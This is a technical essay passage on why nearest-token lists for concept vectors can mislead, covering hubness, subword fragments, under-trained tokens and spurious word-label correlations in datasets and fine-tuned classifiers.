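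A small part of a concept vector can therefore decide how tokens rank in a word list. Suppose the tokens vary 100 times as much along one direction as along the others, and that 1% of the concept vector's squared length lies in that direction. That 1% contributes 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the variance of the scores, about as much as the remaining 99%, which contributes 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. In six of the eight models that Acharya and colleagues tested for it, the high-variance directions carried more information about parts of speech than the low-variance ones did, so a list could contain tokens that match the concept vector in grammar but not in meaning. These were all language models, so CLIP may differ.

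A more reliable baseline has to use the real token embeddings. The simplest version compares them with thousands of random vectors and records the top scores. A better version would use prototypes built without a concept, since real prototypes aren't random vectors. The Cai team already had four images for each concept-free prompt. They could subtract the embeddings of images from the same prompt from one another, cluster the differences and look up the nearest tokens as before. If these prototypes often scored .18 with their nearest token, the same score for a real prototype would be weak evidence that the token is related to the concept.

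Acharya and colleagues show how useful a matched baseline can be. Their method for transferring concept vectors from one language to another relied on particular directions in the vocabulary's variance. It beat a simpler method in 50.3% of comparisons. When they replaced those directions with random ones that had the same amounts of variance, it won 51.0%, so the particular directions made no measurable difference.

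### Tokens that are close to everything

In spaces with many dimensions, a few points tend to be among the nearest neighbours of very many others, which is known as hubness. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, illustrate the cause with 10,000 distances between random points. The distances vary widely in 3 dimensions, but in 300 dimensions most are around 25 and none is below 20, so all points are almost equally far apart. A point slightly nearer the centre than the rest then becomes the nearest neighbour of many others without being close to any of them. Cosine similarity has the same problem, because for vectors of equal length it ranks neighbours in the same order as distance does.

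"Refused" may be a hub, a token that is close to many unrelated vectors. It appears in 6 of the 95 lists that Cai and colleagues printed: four under "self-harm", one under "harassment" and one under "violence". With four tokens in each list and 49,408 to choose from, the average token appears in fewer than 0.01 lists. A high count isn't enough to identify a hub, since "graffiti" appears in five lists, but always with words for paint, stencils or street art. "Refused" appears with "melancholy", "syrian", "noches" (Spanish for "nights"), "fleeing" and "sidewalks". The "self-harm" prototypes may instead be close to one another and therefore share neighbours. Looking up the nearest tokens for a thousand vectors from unrelated concepts would help distinguish these explanations, because a hub would keep appearing there too.

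Hubs can be legitimate when a language model predicts the next token. Nielsen and colleagues found that a few tokens, such as "the", "and" and the comma, are among the ten most likely in thousands of contexts, but these tokens are common and often correct. On one collection of texts, the model Pythia was right 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28% of the time otherwise. The same reasoning doesn't apply to lists of similar vectors, and Nielsen and colleagues advise against such comparisons without a correction for hubness. A simple correction is to subtract each token's average score over many unrelated vectors from its score. If "refused" scored .19 for a prototype but .12 on average, only .07 would be specific to that prototype.

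### Fragments that stand for whole words

"Inciner" is easier to explain because it occurs only in "incinerate" and related words, and captions with those words tend to accompany pictures of fires and furnaces. The fragment can therefore take on much of those words' meaning during training. The same probably applies to "extingui", which appears with "riot" and "burn", and to "boudo", which appears with "lingerie" and must come from "boudoir". A reader can complete these fragments because each begins only one family of words. "Pant" is more doubtful because it could begin "pants", "panther" or "pantry".

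Many words are split into pieces unrelated to their meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "patrolling", which the tokenizer of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, cuts into "pat" and "rolling". The model has to work out the word's meaning from the combination, and it does this over a series of layers that each update the vector at every token's position.

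Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to identify tokens from these vectors. At the last token of names and multi-token words, information about that token and the earlier ones faded quickly in the early layers, although the researchers had thought that the vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars" might contain information about "Star". They call this fading token erasure and suggest that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole, as if it had a second, implicit vocabulary of words and phrases. The evidence is indirect, and when they used erasure to search for such items in ordinary text, they missed many multi-token words.

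Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested how Llama 2 builds words from smaller pieces. They took words that are normally a single token, split them in two, and compared the vectors for the split and whole versions near the end of the network. "Po" and "or" gave a vector with a cosine similarity of .91 to the one for "poor", but "err" and "or" reached only .48 with "error". They then copied the output of single components from a successful run into a failed one to see which components matter.

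When the two words shared their last piece, as "poor" and "error" do, the most important component was attention in the model's second layer, which moves information from one position to another. Copying its output moved the failed run's result 53% of the way to the other word on average. When the words shared their first piece, as "folder" ("fo" + "lder") and "food" ("fo" + "od") do, copying attention's output moved the result only 1% of the way. Copying the output of the same layer's MLP, a small network that processes each position separately, moved it 53%. So attention brings information about the first piece to the last position, and the MLP combines it with information about the last piece. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models.

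Where a word is split also matters. Splitting "advanced" into "Ad" and "vanced" worked almost as well as keeping it whole, and the model continued with words such as "technology". When the word was split into "advance" and "d", the model continued with "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". A fragment's meaning therefore depends on its neighbours, which a list of isolated tokens leaves out.

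CLIP's text encoder may assemble words differently from these language models, but a fragment in a CLIP list is easy to check by running the whole words that contain it through the encoder. If "incinerator" scores higher than "inciner", the fragment probably represents the whole word. If "pants", "panther" and "pantry" all score lower than "pant", the fragment may be in the list for another reason.

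### Tokens with little training

"Capsu" is odd because the vocabulary also has "capsule" and "capsules", so captions with those words don't contain the fragment as a token. Such fragments exist because byte-pair encoding merges short tokens into longer ones but keeps the short ones in the vocabulary, even if the tokenizer rarely uses them afterwards.

A token's embedding starts out as random numbers, and training shapes it mainly through texts that contain the token. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens, which make a language model produce erratic output, to too few occurrences in training. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined under-trained tokens in three models for computer code. In StarCoder2, 44% were variable names or parts of them, which the tokenizer had picked up from a few large code collections. In the other two, most were words or characters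 in non-Latin scripts. Some were intermediate pieces like "capsu".

*MUTANT* (2025) finds these tokens by adding dummy tokens that never occur in the training data, averaging their embeddings after training, and looking for real tokens close to the average. This method found far more of them with a tokenizer built only from words and pieces of words than with one that used the last tenth of its vocabulary for multi-word phrases. The method works because untrained embeddings resemble one another, which also means that a concept vector that happens to point towards them could have several of these tokens in its top-token list at once.

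Under-trained tokens could get into a list with low scores even if their embeddings were entirely random. By the formula above, the best of 1,000 random embeddings in 768 dimensions would score about .11, more than the .09 of "thren" and "kilom". This is only a rough guide for CLIP, because Cai and colleagues compared the prototypes with the text encoder's output for each token, not with the raw embeddings. Counting how often "thren" occurs in CLIP's training captions would be more informative. "Capsu" looks less like an untrained token. It appears with "sesh" and "drug" in one list, and "capsule" appears with "sesh" and "antidote" in another, so the fragment seems to have acquired a meaning similar to that of "capsule" despite its limited use.

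### Learned prompts and their nearest words

The text versions of the prototypes are learned prompts, which consist of numbers instead of words. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words to a learned prompt can be thoroughly misleading. They trained prompts for five text-classification tasks with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and added a penalty that kept each prompt close to an unrelated text:

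$$\text{total loss}=\text{task loss}+\gamma\cdot\text{distance from the chosen text}$$

The number γ sets the strength of the penalty. The team used 62 texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On four of the five tasks, the prompts' nearest tokens reproduced at least 94% of the chosen text on average, and accuracy was no more than 2% lower than with unrestricted prompts. The nearest tokens of one prompt, used to grade film reviews on a five-point scale, spelled out a line of code. Its accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as an unrestricted prompt's. Keeping the prompts close to a correct description of the task worked no better than keeping them close to irrelevant text.

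This is possible because each token is the nearest one to a whole region of vectors. If the only two tokens were at 0 and 10 on a line, every number below 5 would count as the first token, although a model could respond very differently to 1 and to 4. Real prompts have hundreds of dimensions per position, and a model's many layers can amplify small differences, so the vectors can change enough to solve a task while their nearest tokens stay the same. This has limits, since Khashabi and colleagues had much less success with prompts of only four tokens.

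They deliberately searched for misleading prompts, so their result doesn't show that an ordinary learned prompt is misleading. Cai and colleagues also avoid the most direct form of the problem by using the encoder's summary of the whole prompt instead of looking up the nearest token for each position. The lists should therefore give some information about the direction of the image prototype.

When the system uses the prototype, Stable Diffusion receives the whole learned prompt, but training only controlled the prompt's summary. Two prompts with nearly the same summary, and so the same four nearest tokens, could differ in other ways and have different effects on an image. To find out what a prototype suppresses, one has to generate images with and without it.

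### Names given afterwards

A description can make an ambiguous list of tokens seem clear. Prototype 15 of "harassment" has the tokens "smiles", "smiley", "joyful" and "laughter", which Cai and colleagues describe as "discomforting displays of forced friendliness". None of the four words suggests discomfort or force, and someone who saw them without the heading "harassment" would probably call the prototype "happiness". The generator may have drawn forced smiles, as the description assumes, but it may also have drawn ordinary ones, in which case the system could steer cheerful pictures away from smiling.

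The description of prototype 10 of "illegal activity" has a similar weakness. It mentions contraband hidden in clothing, but the only word in the list that could refer to clothing is "pant", at .08. The printed tables also have 95 lists instead of the expected 112. If the team left out the lists they found hardest to read, the printed lists are more coherent than the full set.

Automatic labelling can build in the same preference for a meaningful name. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) grouped the internal vectors of several language models into clusters and had another model, Mistral Small, name each cluster in two to six words. They instructed it to describe the grammatical function of prefixes, suffixes and stems instead of calling them "fragments" or "subwords". They also instructed it to prefer specific names to generic ones and to avoid vague labels unless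 all the tokens shared the property.

This advice is sensible for a cluster of verbs ending in "-ing", because "verb suffix" is more informative than "fragments". But "fragments" might be the most accurate name available for "thren", "kilom" and "pant". The naming instructions don't include an option to say that the tokens have nothing in common. However, Specht and colleagues call the names hypotheses and don't use them to find or compare clusters. When they ask the model to sort clusters into types, they withhold the names and allow the answer "unclear".

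The same precautions would help with the Cai tables. A person or model could label the lists without seeing the concept's name, with lists for random vectors mixed in. If the labeller also described the random lists confidently, there would be little reason to trust its descriptions of the real ones.

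## How labelled datasets tie words to a concept

"Mural" needs a different explanation from "thren" or "kilom". It is an ordinary word with a clear meaning, so if it ends up near "illegal activity", that is probably because murals and illegality occurred together in the data. This can happen by accident, through the way people collect and write examples, or through the choice of negatives. A whole theme can also appear more often under one label, which ties the theme's words to that label. For a model trained on web images, captions can create the association without any labelling. Separating these causes matters because more data removes accidental associations but does not correct a bias in how the data is collected.

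### Chance in small datasets

In a small dataset, some words end up mostly on one side of the label by luck. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, estimated how many. They considered uninformative words, which in the long run are equally common in both classes. They call such a word spurious if the logarithm of the ratio between its observed frequencies in the two classes exceeds a threshold. The expected number of spurious words is at least

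$$V\left(1-\Phi\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)\right),\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)$$

Here V is the number of uninformative words, D is the number of examples, p is the probability that an example contains a given uninformative word, and γ is the threshold. The typical size of the log ratio by chance alone is σ, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The bracket is therefore the probability that a given uninformative word passes the threshold by chance.

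Suppose there are 5,000 uninformative words, each in 2% of the examples, and γ = 1, so a word counts as spurious if it is at least 2.7 times as common among the positives. With 400 examples, σ² is 49/400 = 0.1225 and σ is 0.35. The threshold is then 2.86 standard deviations away, each word has a 0.0021 probability of passing it, and the expected number of spurious words is about 11. With 4,000 examples, the threshold is nine standard deviations away and the expected number is practically zero.

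Eleven is far too low, because the formula only gives a lower bound. With half the examples in each class, the variance in the proof is (4/D)(1/p − 1), four times the σ² in the formula. This doubles σ to 0.7 and raises the expected number to about 380. For example, a word in 2% of the examples should occur about four times in each class of 200, but a split of six to two isn't unusual and makes the word three times as common among the positives. The normal approximation is rough for such small counts, but the number is certainly in the hundreds, and about as many other words will be more common among the negatives by a similar margin. With 4,000 examples, the word should occur 40 times in each class, and a split such as 59 to 21 almost never happens by chance, so the larger variance still gives almost no spurious words.

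A bigger dataset moves the problem to rarer words. If a word occurs in only 0.2% of 4,000 examples, the expected count is again four per class, and 5,000 such words would include about 390 spurious ones. Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, use rarity to find spurious words. They start from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and a label y occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

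$$\text{PMI}(w,y)=\log\frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}$$

They then subtract a penalty for frequency, so that the highest-ranked words are rare and strongly associated with a label. Their example is "Nolan", a film director's name, in positive reviews. This works for finding suspect words, but it can't define spuriousness, since "exquisite" is also rare in reviews and does express praise.

Kuleshov and colleagues suggest that chance correlations explain why classifiers are easy to fool with synonyms. If "definitely" happened to occur more often in positive reviews and "certainly" did not, replacing "certainly" with "definitely" would raise the classifier's score without changing the meaning. In their experiments on Yelp reviews, replacing about 10% of the words with chosen near-synonyms reduced one neural network's accuracy from 94.7% to 33.2%, while random replacements left it at 94.5%. The experiment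 doesn't isolate the effect of chance correlations, because a classifier can have good reason to treat some near-synonyms differently. Kuleshov and colleagues point out, for example, that "awfully" can intensify praise as well as criticism.

The Cai study uses 400 prompts for each harmful concept, which is few enough for a word to become associated with a label by chance. Pairing the prompts partly protects against this, because a word that occurs in both prompts of a pair doesn't favour either label.

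### Habits of the people and models who write examples

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is the best-known dataset whose collection method reveals the label. Paid online workers read a photo caption and wrote three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. A classifier is supposed to compare a new sentence with the caption and decide which of the three types it is.

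Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier without showing it the captions. It got 67% of the answers right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. The workers had taken shortcuts when writing the sentences. They wrote true sentences by making the caption vaguer, so "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" predict a true sentence. For a sentence that might be true, they added a purpose or a detail such as "tall" or "sad". For a false one, they used "nobody" or "no", or described someone sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" also predicts a false sentence, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

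The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. They included a worked example with two dogs running through a field, where the true sentence mentions "animals outdoors" and the possible one adds a purpose, catching a stick. Gururangan and colleagues think this primed the workers. They didn't test it by changing the example, but the overlap is striking. Hiring more workers would tend to cancel out personal habits, but not a bias caused by instructions that everybody reads.

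Language models now write many datasets, and early evidence suggests that words are more strongly tied to labels in their data than in data written by people. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Classifiers that saw only the new sentences were right 86–96% of the time on the models' data, against 72% for the same type of classifier on the human data. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by describing people in a swimming pool. "Swimming" occurs 16,281 times in GPT-4's 133,629 training pairs, and 92% of the sentences with the word are contradictions. In an equally large sample of the human data, the most frequent word that signals a contradiction, "sleeping", occurs 1,747 times.

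The instructions influenced the wording here too. Two of Llama's give-away words for sentences that might be true, "Someone" and "catch", came from the example in the prompt. Proebsting and Poliak used models from 2023, and newer ones may vary their sentences more. But a model that writes a whole dataset is in effect a single annotator, so no other writers' habits can offset its own.

Checking the labels doesn't reveal this problem, because it appears only in word counts across many examples. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's pairs by hand and agreed with 94% of the labels, slightly more than for the human data. For example, "Two women are swimming in a pool" does contradict a caption about a hike.

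Spurious word associations also occur in text that wasn't written for a classifier. Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *GrASP*, searched a collection of old newsgroup posts for patterns that separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism or other religious matters. They found 133 patterns and judged 40 of them irrelevant to the topic, including the names "Keith" and "Mozumder", the word "cheers" and some punctuation. Such patterns reflect who posted in each group and how they signed off.

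### Identity words in toxicity data

Datasets of toxic comments have a more harmful version of the same problem. Early classifiers trained on them gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and traced this kind of error to imbalances in the training data. People who attack a group usually name it, so the group's name becomes more common among toxic comments. For example, the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes how annotators rightly mark comments containing "Muslims" or "Islam" as Islamophobic when they attack Muslims, and models then associate those words with toxicity.

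Civil Comments is a set of 1.8 million comments, each rated by several people. According to *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019), about 8% of all the comments are toxic, compared with 15% of those that mention Muslims and 19% of those that mention gay or lesbian people. Mentions of gay or lesbian people are about 2.7 times as common among toxic comments as among the rest, which is almost exactly the threshold of γ = 1 used above. The set has 11,060 comments with such mentions, too many for chance to explain the imbalance. But 81% of them are not toxic, so a classifier that labelled comments toxic because of the mention alone would usually be wrong.

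Identifying which stage of collection is responsible is harder. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three candidates: the mix of people who post, the prejudices of those who label, and how comments are chosen for labelling. If the mix of posters is the cause, the data accurately reflects the unpleasant comments on the website. If the labellers' prejudices are the cause, some of the labels are wrong, and better sampling won't correct them.

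The problem persists in later classifiers. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) is a repeat study of *HateBench*, a benchmark for hate speech detectors. Among texts about gay people, Google's Perspective classifier correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, including one that begins "Gay people are awesome". Only about 15% of these flags were correct.

However, some of the apparent bias can come from the test. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) compared error rates with and without controlling for what the test sentences say about each group. One language model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. With the control, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.2 to 7.8). Eight of the model's 13 false alarms about Black people involved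 slurs that group members use among themselves, and the benchmark includes such sentences only for certain groups. The Perspective result has no such control, so part of it might have a similar cause, although the "awesome" sentence contains no slur.

### Competency problems and a test for single words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, model biased data collection and provide a test for its effects. They call a task a competency problem if no single word gives any information about the label on its own. If there are two labels, half of the examples containing any given word should then be positive. They believe that understanding language is such a task, the claim Eisenstein was answering.

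In their model, a person draws examples from an ideal, balanced source. Whenever a particular word appears with the negative label, the person rejects the example with probability r and draws again. Among examples with the word, all the positives survive but only a share 1 − r of the negatives does, so the probability that such an example is positive is

$$\frac{1}{1+(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

For r = 0 this is one half. If a collector who wants pictures of lawful behaviour discards eight out of every nine murals as unsuitable, r is 0.89 and 90% of the remaining murals have the label "illegal". The formula doesn't depend on the number of examples, so collecting ten times as many in the same way gives the same 90%, with less random variation.

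The test asks whether a word's share of positives is further from the expected share than luck would explain:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them that are positive, and p₀ is the share expected if the word is uninformative. Suppose half the examples in a dataset have the label "illegal", and "mural" occurs in 50 examples, 45 of which have that label. Then p̂ is 0.9, p₀ is 0.5, and z is 0.4 divided by 0.071, or about 5.7.

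Among 5,000 words, chance alone would produce many z values as high as 2, which would normally count as significant. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the permitted error rate by the number of words. This raises the threshold to about 4.4 for a two-sided test at 5%, and to about 4.6 for the stricter one-sided test at 1% that Gardner and colleagues use. "Mural" exceeds both thresholds, so its association with the label is very unlikely to be due to chance.

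Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, with an expected share of one third for each of the three labels, and found many more suspicious words than earlier work had. The test's strongest results for the "might be true" label were "for" and "to". Both words favour that label only slightly, but they are so frequent that the preference can't be luck. A list ranked by PMI would miss them because PMI doesn't account for the amount of evidence.

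A high z therefore means the evidence for an association is strong, but the association itself may be weak. For mentions of gay or lesbian people in Civil Comments, with p₀ = 0.08, z is above 40, although most of those comments are harmless. Conversely, a word that always has the same label gets a z of only √n when p₀ is one half, so a word in fewer than 20 examples can't reach 4.4. The test therefore doesn't flag the rare words that match a label by chance in the Kuleshov calculation, or rare words that reflect a real bias.

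The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. If the 50 examples with "mural" came from five templates with ten variations each, they would amount to only about five independent choices. Even if all five had the same label, z would be only about 2.2. For a concept dataset made from templates, counting templates is safer than counting prompts.

The definition of a competency problem is more controversial than the test. Eisenstein shows that the definition is hard to satisfy. In his small model of restaurant reviews, every word is uninformative only if opinions don't depend on the dish and positive and negative reviews both use negation exactly half the time. Larger grammars add more conditions, so in practice nearly every word is correlated with some label, and with enough data nearly every word fails the test. Joshi and colleagues object that there is no reason to expect necessary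 words such as "not" to be uninformative.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, raise two further objections. The first is that some correlations are useful knowledge. People are usually happy to receive a gift, for example, and a reader with no other information should assume so. The second is that a dataset can pass the test even though pairs of words still predict the label. In their example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, but a classifier can memorise the pairs without learning what "not" does, and will then misclassify "not very good".

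For "illegal activity", the test can flag both "mural" and "burglary". A person still has to decide that burglary makes the label correct and a mural doesn't, but the test narrows 5,000 words to a list short enough for them to go through.

### What the negatives leave out

A concept vector depends on the negative examples as much as on the positive ones. If the positives are city scenes and the negatives are landscapes, everything urban will separate them. Contrast pairs are supposed to prevent this by changing only the concept, but this is difficult in practice. The example pair for "sexual" in the Cai study replaces "artistic nude silhouette" with "casual clothing", which removes the art and the silhouette along with the nudity.

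Suppose 40 of 400 positive prompts describe someone spraying graffiti on a wall, and in the matching negatives the same person walks past a clean wall. The word "paint" then occurs in 40 positives and no negatives, which gives a z of 6.3. If 20 of those negatives instead mention both paint and the owner's permission, z drops to 2.6, well below the threshold.

This repair works for text but not for images, which rarely show whether the person spraying had permission. Subtracting the image embeddings of authorised and unauthorised spraying would leave little more than noise. Anyone building pairs from images must either let the presence of paint vary with the label or fail to capture the offence.

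Gardner and colleagues studied a related problem, in which people make new examples by editing existing ones. Under strong assumptions about independence, they prove that editing removes correlations between single words and labels from the new examples if the edits change the label half the time, regardless of which words are edited. The new label is then equally likely to match the old one or differ from it, so a word that predicted the old label does not predict the new one.

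They used this result to compare two datasets. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, edits involving the typical word changed the answer 43% of the time, and almost all words in the edited questions passed the test. In a set of film reviews, the edits always reversed the sentiment. The edited reviews had as many suspicious words as the originals, as expected if the words that the editors left unchanged had become associated with the opposite sentiment.

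Contrast pairs for a concept also reverse the label every time, but a concept dataset includes both halves of each pair. This gives good protection against incidental words in the background, which occur in both halves and so are perfectly balanced across the labels. It gives no protection against incidental words in the edit, because a word that the edit removes is perfectly correlated with the label even if it has nothing to do with the concept. By the same reasoning, a dataset on illegal activity would also need edits that add, remove or repaint a mural without changing the label.

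### Many words for one theme

Counting words one at a time can miss a correlation spread over many words. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for such correlations in reviews in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*. They use "concept" for what a review mentions, such as food or price. "Theme" is clearer here, because the concept the classifier is meant to detect is sentiment.

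In one example, the training reviews that mention burgers or salsa are positive, and the model also classifies a complaint about an underwhelming Thai steak as positive. The model had associated the theme of food with positive reviews. Because "Thai steak" never occurred in training, counting single words could not have predicted the mistake.

Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT mark which of 70,117 shoe reviews mentioned size, colour or style, then ranked words by their PMI with each theme. In a check on restaurant reviews, ChatGPT's labels agreed with human ones 90% of the time. The top ten words for size include "sizing" and "small" but also "9m", "8w" and "95". "9m" means a size 9 shoe of medium width, but a reader who didn't know the list came from shoe reviews might take it for noise. The list for style includes "stylish" and "frumpy", but also "swedish" and "all-time", which are less obviously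 related. PMI favours rare words, so some of these associations may be accidental.

The same thing could happen with graffiti. Suppose ten words for painted walls, such as "mural", "streetart" and "wallart", each occur in ten examples, nine of them labelled illegal. Each word has a z of 2.5 and goes unnoticed. If no example contains more than one of these words, the group has 90 illegal examples out of 100 and a z of 8, but someone has to group the words first to find this. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues grouped words automatically with a dictionary that arranges them under broader terms. In SNLI, their method grouped "lunch", "pizza", "dessert" and "picnic" into a pattern that predicts contradictions. A general dictionary is unlikely to list "9m" or "streetart", which is a reason to use a language model instead, as Zhou and colleagues did.

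Whether a theme affects predictions is a separate matter from whether it leans towards one label. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect by comparing accuracy on reviews with and without the theme:

$$\text{Bias}=\left(A_{1}^{\text{with}}-A_{1}^{\text{without}}\right)-\left(A_{0}^{\text{with}}-A_{0}^{\text{without}}\right)$$

A₁ is the accuracy on positive reviews and A₀ the accuracy on negative ones, in per cent. A model that treats the theme as a sign of a positive review does better on positive reviews that mention it and worse on negative ones, so its bias is above zero. A small language model trained on ordinary film reviews had a bias of 12.1 for music, which occurs mostly in positive reviews. For colour in the shoe reviews, where the measure averages over pairs of the five star ratings, the bias was 1.4. It rose to 15.0 when Zhou and colleagues removed the negative reviews that mention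 colour from the training data. But the same treatment lowered the bias for music to 8.3, so a more imbalanced dataset doesn't always produce a more biased model.

### Captions from the web

Cai and colleagues suspected that web captions had already tied graffiti to crime before anyone built a concept dataset. Counting captions can test this, but the choice of what to count matters, because an association can be strong even if few captions express it. In a hypothetical set of a million captions, 2,000 mention graffiti and 1,000 mention crime. If the two were unrelated, about two captions would mention both. If 60 do, the combination is 30 times as common as expected by chance, although 97% of the graffiti captions don't mention crime. The relevant figure for an image generator given a prompt about crime is the 6% of crime captions that mention graffiti, while for a classifier judging a mural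 it is the 3% of graffiti captions that mention crime.

Captions are also a poor guide to how often graffiti is illegal, because people leave out what they take for granted. Schwartz and Stanovsky cite an estimate that texts state only 12% of the information they convey. Someone who photographs a commissioned mural has no reason to write that it is legal, but a reporter covering an arrest will mention the offence. A collection could therefore contain mostly legal murals, and its captions could still link painted walls with crime.

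Counting words would also miss pictures of painted walls whose captions say only "vandalism", so a proper count has to include what is in the images. It should also be broken down by website, because local news sites and street-art blogs may describe the same wall in very different terms, and the association a model learns will depend on how much of each its training data contains.

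## How fine-tuning pulls ordinary words towards a label

Counting words in a dataset or in captions shows what a model could learn, but the model may not learn all of it. Chew and colleagues looked for the effect inside the model by tracking how word vectors move during fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, a developer takes a model that has learned general language from a large body of text and trains it further on labelled examples of one task. Unlike training a probe, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can also change the vectors of ordinary words.

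### Neighbours before and after

The main experiments used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and two datasets: Amazon product reviews labelled positive or negative, and comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic. The team filtered 50,000 training examples from each. They kept reviews with the word "book" only if they were positive, reviews with "movie" only if they were negative, and comments with "people" only if they were toxic. For comparison, they trained a second model on an unfiltered random sample of the same size.

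To find a word's neighbours, they ran the word through the model on its own and averaged the outputs of the last layer. They did the same for all 50,265 tokens in RoBERTa's vocabulary and ranked them by cosine similarity. These are some of the nearest tokens:

| Word | Label in the training data | Neighbours before fine-tuning | Neighbours after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| movie | always negative | film, music, picture | disappointing, flawed, fooled |
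| book | always positive | store, library, craft | perfect, benefited, remarkable |
| people | always toxic | women, money, citizens | idiots, stupidity, coward |
| Spielberg | 92% positive | spiegel, rosenberg, iceberg | exquisite, dedicated, lasting |
| Canada | 94% toxic | Spain, Australia, France | hypocrisy, stupid, idiots |

The last two rows come from datasets that the team didn't filter, so the effect also occurs with correlations that nobody planted. "Spielberg" comes from SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews.

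Training only rewards the model for getting the label right. If the last layer already treats the region around "disappointing" as negative, moving "movie" into that region is an easy way to classify the filtered reviews correctly. "Book" and "movie" started out close together and ended up among words of opposite sentiment. The team also tried weaker filters, where 80% or 90% of the reviews followed the rule. In their plots, the two words move apart in both cases, and further at 90%.

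### The spurious score

New neighbours aren't suspicious on their own. *Text2Token* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned to produce text embeddings. The tokens closest to one text changed a lot, but the new ones included "drums" and the fragment "tamb", which fit with "instrument" and "string" in the text. By contrast, the neighbours of "movie" are suspicious because they have become strongly negative, although the word expresses no opinion.

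Chew and colleagues measure this with a spurious score:

$$S=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|f^*\!\left(N_i^{\text{before}}\right)-f^*\!\left(N_i^{\text{after}}\right)\right|$$

N_i is the word's i-th nearest neighbour before or after fine-tuning, and K is 100. f* is a reference classifier, trained on the unfiltered data, that gives the probability that a neighbour belongs to one fixed class, such as positive. Suppose there are only two neighbours, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 before fine-tuning and 0.05 and 0.15 afterwards. The changes are 0.65 and 0.45, so the score is their average, 0.55. The published scores seem to be in percentage points, which would make this score 55.

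"Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on the unfiltered ones. "People" scored 28.72 and 2.79, respectively. "Film" scored 0.03 in both cases, even though it was one of the nearest neighbours of "movie" before fine-tuning, so someone who checked the model with "film" would not notice the problem.

Scores for different words are hard to compare. If 70% of a word's neighbours are positive at the start, that share can fall by 70 points but rise by only 30. The lower score for "people" therefore doesn't prove that "people" moved less than "movie". The score also measures only change, so a word that was already among insults before fine-tuning could score close to zero.

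### The damage to the classifier

The fine-tuned RoBERTa was right 95.7% of the time on test reviews filtered in the same way as its training data. Its accuracy fell to 53.3% on unfiltered reviews that contained "book" or "movie". For toxicity, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 50.3%. Models trained on unfiltered data reached 95.6% for reviews and 82.2% for toxicity on the same difficult examples.

A classifier that relied only on "book" and "movie" would be right whenever a review followed the filter's rule, so its accuracy would be 50% if half of them do. The score of 53.3% therefore suggests that the model largely ignored the rest of the review when one of these words was present. A developer who tested it only on data with the same bias would see 95.7% accuracy and have no reason to suspect this.

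### Spurious tokens that nobody planted

In the unfiltered toxicity data, 89% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. After fine-tuning, the word's neighbours included obscenities and the names of other groups. Balancing the classes probably contributed to this high share. Only 8% of the original comments are toxic, so making the two classes equal in size means discarding about 91% of the non-toxic comments. If 19 of every 100 comments that mention gay people were toxic, balancing would keep all 19 but only about 7 of the other 81, raising the toxic share from 19% to 73%. The model would then mostly see the mention with the toxic label, even though balancing doesn't make the mention any more informative.

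Chew and colleagues also used the score to search for spurious tokens automatically. They had no unbiased reference classifier, so they used the fine-tuned model to rate the neighbours. Three people judged whether each of the highest-scoring words was causally related to the label. For SST2, they judged 60% of the top ten and 53% of the top fifty spurious. For the earlier method by Wang and colleagues, which needs several datasets for the same task, the figures were 40% and 32%. For the Amazon reviews and the toxic comments, half of the top ten were judged spurious.

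These figures are hard to judge. Most words in a vocabulary have nothing to do with sentiment, so a random list might do even better on this test. The annotators judged only what the words mean, and the evaluation would also need to show that the words change the classifier's predictions.

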